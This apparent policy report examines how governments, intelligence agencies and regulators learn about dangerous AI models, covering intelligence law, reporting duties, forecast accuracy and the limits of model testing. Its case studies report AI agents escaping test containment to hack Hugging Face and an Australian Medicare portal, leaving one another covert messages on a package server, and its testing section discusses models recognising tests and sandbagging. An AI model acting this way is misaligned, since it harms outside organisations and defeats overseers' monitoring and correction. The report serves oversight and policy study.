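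The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, shows how the office works. Independent experts drafted it in public rounds with about a thousand participants, whereas intelligence agencies rarely let anyone outside government comment on a draft. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, though Meta refused.

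### China

China also has a public AI safety body and a powerful security ministry, but outsiders cannot say with confidence how the two are related. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes that represents China in talks abroad. The Cyberspace Administration, a regulator, requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as other harms.

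China's Ministry of State Security handles both foreign intelligence and domestic security. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so the ministry could probably get a developer's test results if it wanted them. This is inferred from the ministry's powers and doesn't show that it tests frontier models or shares anything with the association.

### Closeness to intelligence and publication

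Britain's record so far doesn't suggest that an institute publishes less as it moves closer to the intelligence agencies. While Beaumont, on loan from GCHQ, ran UK AISI, it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered chemistry and biology as well as cyber. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the report would become a regular publication. In early August 2026, shortly before the change of director became public, the institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had targeted real people. It had stopped the agents about a week earlier.

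The United States is the only clear case in which a government testing body has stopped reporting publicly. Anonymous sources blame White House officials for that decision, not the NSA. Political control may therefore affect an institute's openness more than its ties to intelligence agencies do, which is a reason to watch what UK AISI publishes now that it is at the centre of government.

This evidence is incomplete because outsiders can count the reports the institute publishes but not any that an agency persuaded it to drop. AITAC could also change the pattern. The terrorism centre on which it seems to be modelled publishes a one-word threat level and keeps the reasoning secret. If ministers come to rely on AITAC's papers, the institute's published tests may make up less of the evidence behind their decisions.

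### What smaller countries borrow

Canada and Australia can receive intelligence through the Five Eyes, but the joint warning of June 2026 does not show whether their cyber agencies reached their own view or mostly trusted the Americans. France collects more of its own intelligence but is outside that alliance. The EU's AI Office depends on the member states.

Testing a closed model requires the developer's permission and, since September 2026, perhaps the US government's as well. Countries that cannot get access can still read another institute's results, so UK AISI's reports are valuable to other countries. Britain also uses outside assessments when they are good enough. For example, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a public review led by the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, when he warned the Commons committee that risks might come from models themselves.

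| | Host of the testing body | Legal power over developers | Route to secret information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office | None; voluntary agreements | Staff from GCHQ; work with the NCSC, Dstl and MI5's AITAC | Regular test reports; AITAC's practice not yet clear |
| France | Partnership steered by the SGDSN and the economy ministry | None of its own | Through ANSSI and the SGDSN | Joint test results |
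| Canada | Industry department | None | Can consult CSE's cyber centre | Mainly academic research |
| Australia | Industry department | None; advises regulators | Can consult the Australian Signals Directorate | Too new to judge |
| European Union | European Commission | Can demand information and fine | Whatever member states choose to share | Rules and guidance, drafted with public comment |

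## Who can find out what happens inside a domestic AI company?

A dangerous accident could begin with an unreleased model inside a law-abiding company, with no foreign power involved. Safety institutes can examine such a model only if the company lets them. Intelligence agencies have stronger means of finding things out, but legislators wrote most intelligence law with hostile governments, spies and terrorists in mind, and restricted what the agencies may do at home. Regulators can make demands of a domestic company, though many of their rules apply only after it has put a model on the market or someone has been harmed.

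### American intelligence law

Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947 and denied it "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", partly because some members feared an American Gestapo. The act now defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations and people, or about international terrorism. Counter-intelligence covers spying, sabotage and assassination by the same kinds of actor, so an experimental model in an American company's data centre fits neither definition.

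Congress later adopted a broader category, "national intelligence", which can include "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland security". An AI system that nobody could stop would surely qualify, so the Director of National Intelligence could ask analysts to assess the danger. But the definition doesn't give any agency new power to collect the evidence.

President Reagan set the main rules for intelligence collection in Executive Order 12333 in 1981. The order gives special protection to "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and any company incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. An ordinary American AI developer is therefore a US person. Agencies may collect information about it only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information falls into one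 of the order's categories. These include public information, information the company agrees to provide, and foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, such as training a model in California.

The order also blocks some obvious workarounds. It restricts officers' ability to join an American organisation without disclosing whom they work for, so an agency could not simply place someone in an AI laboratory. It also forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what they may not do themselves, so the NSA could not ask Australia's signals agency to spy on OpenAI, even though OpenAI is a foreign company to that agency.

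An agency generally needs an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 to wiretap a company's staff for intelligence purposes. It has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. In 2004 Congress expanded that definition to cover a foreign terrorist with no known sponsor, but it let the change lapse in 2020. Congress has made no similar change to cover an AI agent with no sponsor.

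The FBI has more power to investigate domestic companies than other intelligence agencies because it is also a police force. It can ask a judge for a search warrant if it has probable cause to believe it will find evidence of a crime. But the main federal hacking offences require somebody to access a computer intentionally without permission, and perhaps nobody does so when an AI agent causes an accident. If the AI agent never leaves its developer's own network, there may be no crime to investigate.

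### MI5 and an AI with nobody behind it

The Security Service Act 1989 made MI5 responsible for "the protection of national security" and "in particular" for protection against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of agents of foreign powers, and actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. All of these threats involve people acting with a purpose. If an AI agent shut down a power station while looking for the answer to a test question, it would be hard to call that sabotage.

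"In particular" normally introduces examples, and the act doesn't define national security, so the list probably doesn't limit the general words before it. A lawyer could still argue that it does, which would restrict MI5 to dealing with human enemies. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated what national security requires as largely a question for the government. An AI able to disable critical infrastructure would therefore very probably fall within MI5's function even if nobody had sent it, though an agent that had only read some health statistics probably would not.

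MI5's other functions are less useful here. It can protect Britain's economic well-being, but only against "the actions or intentions of persons outside the British Islands". That can include a foreign company that runs an AI, but not the AI itself, which is not a person in law. MI5 can also help the police with serious crime, but the police would need a human or corporate suspect, because an AI cannot be guilty of a crime.

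MI5 may study any threat that falls within its function. To intercept a company's communications or hack its computers, it needs a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister normally issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Both have to consider whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, including whether MI5 could reasonably get the information less intrusively. A law-abiding company will often answer a written request, so a warrant against one would be hard to justify. If MI5 wanted to know about an accident at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, it would most likely start by asking the company, much as UK AISI does.

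### Help that companies accept

American agencies can do much more with a company's consent. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House told the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to develop partnerships with "willing" companies by early October 2026. The partnerships are meant to secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this as an effort to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. That is ordinary counter-intelligence work.

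The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, so an agency could warn a company that a foreign service was trying to recruit one of its engineers. Government and company testers may attack the company's systems together in red-team exercises. Agencies may help vet staff, presumably by checking records that an ordinary employer cannot see. They may also help protect data centres and join in security research that companies cannot do alone.

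All this is meant to protect AI from people. It reduces the risks from AI itself only incidentally, for example if a red team looking for ways into a research network finds a way out that an agent could use. Section 4(c) does not require a company to report accidents or show anyone its logs, and a company can accept warnings about Chinese spies while disclosing nothing about how its own agents behave.

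Companies may feel pressure to consent. In NSPM-11, the White House also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Refusing a partnership is not listed as such an act, but a company with large defence contracts might not want to take the risk. Similarly, the law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that taking part in the voluntary testing framework may affect a developer's competitive position and its chances of working with the government.

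Government contracts with AI companies are a source of information. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. NSPM-11 addresses this dependence partly through contract clauses intended to stop a supplier from materially changing a model the armed forces rely on unless the government knows and approves. An agency could learn a lot from such contracts about the models it buys, but nothing about a research prototype the company never meant to sell.

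Even if a company consents to give an agency access, its customers may object. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies willingly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, in an operation called SHAMROCK. The senders didn't know until a Senate investigation exposed it, and the scandal helped bring about the 1978 surveillance law. An AI company's logs contain its customers' conversations as well as its own experiments, so a partnership that gave an intelligence agency unrestricted access to them would raise the same objection. Logs of internal test runs are much less sensitive, and an accident of this kind would show up in them.

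### What regulators can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has had the strongest powers since 2 August 2026, when its power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

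The AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market. The office can then ask how the company trained and tested it. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The office may therefore have no occasion to ask about a model that a company never releases.

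California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models that a company keeps to itself. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The state can keep these summaries from the public.

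| Law | Main duties | Models used only inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provide information and access on request; report serious incidents | Mostly exempt | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Covered by the framework and by confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
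| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Similar to California's | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

Illinois has also passed a law, which requires outside audits. Unlike an official who receives only a summary, an auditor with access to records can check whether a company follows its framework. How much an audit reveals about unreleased models depends on what it has to cover.

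California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The one trigger that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and this must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report a near miss, even though a warning would do the most good at that point.

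No federal law requires similar reports. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to order developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to answer questions, but its job is to protect consumers and competition. The Super Intelligence Force may recommend a reporting law in its review early next year.

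### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts many open-weight models, to look for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the hacking, so the incident is close to the kind of accident that existing laws handle worst.

OpenAI's staff had seen trouble much earlier. OpenAI's technical report dates the first known escape attempt to 8 May, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through a server that supplied software packages. By 26 May agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that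 someone or something had taken administrator control of the package server. They shut it down, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents had also been using the server to leave one another messages.

On 8 July agents got out again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and stopped it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model.

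OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's security team to a set of stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI made the connection public the next day. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI.

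The victim therefore noticed the break-in, and the developer noticed that its containment was failing but did not see what this had led to. In its account of the response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. It does not mention contacting any government body. A government body may still have known, since OpenAI had no duty to list everyone it told.

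OpenAI had the power to end the danger, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. No outside body could have acted as quickly. The FBI could have investigated the break-in as a crime, but it would have had to find a person who intended it. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, counter-intelligence officers also had a plausible reason to investigate, because nobody had ruled out a foreign state. That reason mostly disappeared once OpenAI recognised its own agents. American law therefore gives intelligence agencies a stronger claim to investigate before they know the cause than after they learn that it was a domestic accident.

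The regulators were not much better placed. The AI Office's enforcement powers began about two weeks after the disclosure, and a research prototype would probably have been exempt anyway. Because nobody had died or been injured, the duty to report under California's law would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents certainly got round the controls, in a test meant to measure hacking rather than escape. But a company's lawyers and a state attorney general could easily disagree about whether secret messages on a package server amount to deception.

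OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Because the warnings came in May and June, before the period under review, the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. A regulator with the power to demand records could have chosen which dates to examine.

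### The Medicare portal

Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was unreleased, lacked the usual safeguards, and was researching medical spending for an internal test. It got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

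Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the incident. OpenAI found it only because the company reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face affair. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
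| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 17 September | Services Australia briefs its minister's senior advisers |
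| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The intelligence agency heard about the break-in four days before the safety institute did, and contacted OpenAI the next day. Nobody at Services Australia thought to involve the institute, because they were treating the break-in as an ordinary cyber incident. A member of the minister's staff suggested telling the institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

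In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary inquiry that the break-in might never have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify the government, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

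Services Australia could close the portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate could help with the forensic work, but neither could compel OpenAI to open its training records. The federal police could investigate a crime but did not. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the police had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. The AI Safety Institute had no legal power over the company.

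The directorate has since included accidents of this kind among the threats it covers. In its annual cyber threat report in October, it wrote that new threats had emerged from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. An intelligence agency can evidently warn about an AI acting without a sponsor even if it has no authority over the company that built it.

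### What a duty to report would change

On 10 November Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare incident. He plans to create an AI safety regulator through legislation in 2027. It would oversee security during development as well as after release, so it could cover a model like the one that entered the portal. Companies would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, and the regulator would impose penalties. A San Francisco developer's records would still be in the United States, and the regulator's leverage would come mainly from the company's wish to do business in Australia.

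The review also recommended considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm by an AI model. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps, but would no longer need to find someone who intended the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Britain already has a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose staff pay bribes.

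Harsh penalties could make companies slower to admit mistakes, and the reviewers seem to have anticipated this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing limits on how officials may use reports of cyber-attacks. The government has published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see which failures the reviewers considered most serious.

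A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened. At least another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, and nine more before the news reached the prime minister's office. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied to an incident like this, would have cut the 29 days to three, and California's limit would have cut them to 15. Neither would have shortened the earlier delay, because both limits run only from when the company knows that something has happened.

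Better monitoring can shorten that first period. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training and sets off an alarm if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The warning was a large improvement, but the agent had still got in, and officials had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

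## How reliable are secret assessments and published tests?

Officials who hear about a dangerous model, whether from a spy, a test or the developer, have to decide how much to believe. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence agencies don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so they can't tell officials how often past warnings were right. Canada has tracked its analysts' forecasts, which were more accurate than most people would guess.

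### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts rated the probability of each forecast on a scale from 0 to 10. One of them put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at 1 in 10. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then checked what had happened.

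The researchers measured two skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so about three-quarters of the events she rates at 75% occur. Calibration alone isn't very useful. In a city where it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Discrimination is the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

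The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared gap between each forecast f and its outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. They put 94% of events on the right side of 50%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard questions and those most important to policymakers.

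These figures may overstate the analysts' skill a little, because vague forecasts cannot be scored. About 16% of the forecasts had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about a fifth had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later examined 3,622 forecasts, translating words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found that analysts were accurate but underconfident, though they could not score 1,609 of the forecasts. The Five Eyes agencies' warning that the timeline for AI and hacking was "months" would probably have been impossible to score too.

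The people who read intelligence seem to be much worse at judging probabilities than the people who write it. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials, mostly military officers, at four defence colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

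Much of the difference probably arose because the officials answered a survey from intuition, while managers reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they went out. But a minister who reads an assessment of AI also relies partly on intuition, and Mandel and Irwin found that forecasts lost a lot of accuracy when readers supplied their own meanings for words such as "likely".

### From politics to a new technology

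The Canadian analysts mostly forecast political events no more than about a year ahead. They could compare each election or border dispute with many earlier ones, and they soon found out whether they were right. Analysts who forecast an AI catastrophe have no earlier cases to compare it with.

The Canadian scale was also too coarse for catastrophic risks. Its lowest step above zero was 1 in 10, so an analyst who put the chance of a disaster at 5% would have had to write either 10% or zero. Mandel and Barnes tested a correction for the analysts' underconfidence that changed every 75% to 90% and every 10% to zero. It greatly improved calibration across hundreds of ordinary political forecasts. But an agency that applied it to catastrophic risks would report a 10% chance of disaster as zero, removing the warnings it most needed to pass on.

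Checking forecasts against outcomes is less useful for rare events. Suppose an office gives each of 20 independent dangers a 5% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 36% if 5% was the right figure and 82% if the right figure was 1%, so the result favours the lower figure, but only weakly.

The nearest precedent may be forecasts about nuclear proliferation. In a study cited by Friedman, Nicholas Miller found that 199 American intelligence judgements on the subject were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Analysts of AI risk are probably still at the overconfident stage.

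Even short-term forecasts about AI can go badly wrong. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss artificial general intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants noted that forecasts of when it would arrive had been unreliable, although experts' dates had kept moving closer. A briefing paper for the meeting said that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling every seven months.

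On that trend, the figure would have been about four hours by March 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports an estimate from that March of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task set in between. Still, an analyst who relied on the trend for only six months would have made an estimate that was far too low.

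### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Western intelligence agencies have badly overestimated some secret weapons programmes and badly underestimated others. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one around new biotechnologies such as genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the Soviet government was massively expanding the programme when it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The programme came to involve 65,000 people across civilian research centres, ministries and agencies, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg's long history.

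Western governments had suspected that a Soviet biological weapons programme existed. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. According to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, he said the programme was ten times bigger than Western experts had thought, but this is a weak source for the figure.

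Deception was probably the main cause of the underestimate, because much of the weapons work took place in institutes that looked civilian. Sources were also scarce, since much of what outsiders know came from defectors. And many American officials assumed that fear of nuclear retaliation would keep any state from using biological weapons against the United States. A presidential commission wrote in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* (2005) that this assumption led them to take the biological threat less seriously than the nuclear one for many years.

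American deception may have made the danger worse. In the late 1960s the United States spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons work.

The agencies made the opposite error on Iraq. In a joint estimate in October 2002, American agencies judged that the country was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 tons. "These assessments were all wrong," the same commission wrote in *Case Study*, its chapter on Iraq.

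Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons facilities came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because the story fitted what they already believed. The president's daily intelligence briefing made this kind of mistake easier to make. The commission found that its repeated short reports on one subject looked like confirmation, even when they all came from the same source.

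The nuclear judgement depended heavily on Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and dismissed the rockets as a cover story, so almost nothing could have proved them wrong.

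An earlier underestimate had encouraged this suspicion. In November 1990, American analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. Some of them later treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons again. The commission blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

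Secrecy made Britain's assessment of Iraq's weapons less reliable. The Iraq Inquiry describes an MI6 report that helped convince the Joint Intelligence Committee that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. MI6 restricted the report so tightly that defence intelligence experts, who might have questioned it, could not see it.

### The same mistakes about AI

A government that wanted to hide dangerous AI work would have an easier job than the Soviet Union did, because a data centre used for that work can also run an ordinary chatbot.

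Agencies are also likely to have few sources. An engineer who left a Chinese laboratory with an alarming story might be telling the truth, as Pasechnik did, or making it up, as Curveball did. If the model were public, testers could check much of the story themselves, an advantage that analysts of Iraq did not have. If the model existed only on the laboratory's computers, the agency would have to judge whether the engineer was credible.

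Analysts could make the same mistake about large purchases of chips that they made about the tubes. Almost any big data centre could train a dangerous model, so building one is little evidence that anyone intends to. Analysts who have recently missed something will find this hard to remember, and there have been plenty of surprises in 2026.

Officials also need to separate the decision to buy a model from the estimate of its risk. A minister may reasonably refuse to buy a model until its developer has shown that it is safe, but an analyst estimating how likely it is to cause harm has to weigh the evidence on both sides. The analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons programs demanded proof that Iraq had no banned weapons, then presented their conclusion as an estimate.

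Agencies may lack the experts they need to test their assumptions. The commission complained that agencies assessing biological weapons consulted too few outside scientists and rarely tested alternative explanations systematically. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Their advice would be valuable, but they have a commercial interest in what the agencies conclude.

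### How model tests mislead

Safety institutes can repeat a test, which should help them catch this kind of error, but tests have weaknesses of their own.

Testers can miss an ability because they don't try hard enough to draw it out. Suppose a model has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding each time it attempts a break-in. If testers give it ten attempts, they will see no successes 60% of the time, and may report that the model can't break in. An attacker who can make 100 attempts will succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. The attacker needs a target that doesn't react to failed attempts, but many poorly monitored networks meet that condition.

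Real tests have similar limits, such as the ten capped attempts that UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, or the restricted access to Kimi K3. Under these limits, a low score is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a high score.

A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. If a model breaks the rules in 20% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers would record a rate of 2%. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave its belief that a target was fake as a reason to attack it, so a test can also exaggerate how badly a model would behave in real use. Testers who suspect that a model has recognised their test can't correct for this just by adding a safety margin, because they may not know which way to adjust.

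Disguising the tests may get harder, since an agent has already worked out that it was running on UK AISI's platform.

Tests also become saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly everything in them. Both Astra models now reliably solve UK AISI's Zero Energy range, so UK AISI can still use it to compare their speed and cost, but not to measure how much harder a network they could take over. METR has a similar problem, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

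The widest gap is between benchmark results and real harm. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the Washington meeting thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted governments to ask whether a system can automate research or work alone for long periods. This is a fair criticism of exam-style tests, such as the federation's example of the American law school admission test, but it applies less to the newer simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

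Even those tests leave out active defenders and skilled human attackers. The July break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence in one respect, because the agents got into a real company that was trying to keep intruders out. But one incident can't show how often such an attack would work.

Nobody seems to have scored the safety institutes' predictions the way Mandel and Barnes scored the Canadian analysts' forecasts. The institutes have made few that anyone could score, and one of those, UK AISI's forecast about Zero Energy, was wrong.

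### One warning or two

Even a good test for dangerous AI models can give warnings that are often wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a government's test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of safe models. About two-thirds of the models it flags would be safe, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and a method flags 450 of them along with 950 of the 9,500 safe models. Then 450 of the 1,400 warnings are correct, so a flagged model has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. That is much higher than the 5% rate among all the models, but a flagged model is still probably safe.

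Now suppose that a second body tests the same models with an equally good method, and that its mistakes are independent of the first body's. The second body is then no more likely than usual to misjudge a model that the first has misjudged.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies warn | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Only one warns | 90 | 1,710 | 5% |
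| Neither warns | 5 | 7,695 | 0.06% |

Two warnings raise the chance to 81%. If the bodies disagree, their evidence cancels out and the chance goes back to 5%.

These probabilities depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only 0.5% of models were dangerous, a model would have about a 4% chance of being dangerous after one warning and about a 29% chance after two. Officials also have to decide what to do with a single warning. If they act only when both bodies warn, they miss 95 of the 500 dangerous models. If they act on any warning, they miss only five but also restrict 1,805 safe models.

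This reasoning fails if the bodies share their evidence. Suppose the second body repeats the first one's verdict half the time, because both use the same data, and judges independently the rest of the time. The second warning then raises the chance from 32% to only 45%. If the second body always repeats the verdict, the chance stays at 32%.

Shared evidence weakens reassuring findings even more. Two independent all-clears leave a 0.06% chance that the model is dangerous. If the second only repeats the first, the chance is almost 0.6%, roughly nine times as high, although officials would see two all-clears in either case.

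Two government bodies can easily make the same mistake about a frontier model if both get their evidence from its developer. If the developer gives both an early version that is weaker than the one it later releases, both will underestimate the danger. If it gives both the same incomplete logs, both will miss the same incident. Having different staff or reporting to different ministers doesn't prevent this. Writing their own test tasks helps, but they still depend on the developer for the model.

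Officials could also count one result several times. The NCSC used Zero Energy in its warnings to British organisations, and MI5's new AI centre is meant to draw on both the NCSC and UK AISI. A minister who received papers from all three might think that three bodies agreed, even though much of the evidence came from one test. The reports based on Curveball gave the same false impression of agreement.

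Secret intelligence can be independent of a developer, for example if an intercepted message shows that criminals are already using its model to break into networks. But intelligence that a group wants to attack is evidence of the group's intent, not of what the model can do, so officials shouldn't combine it with a test result as if both measured the same thing.

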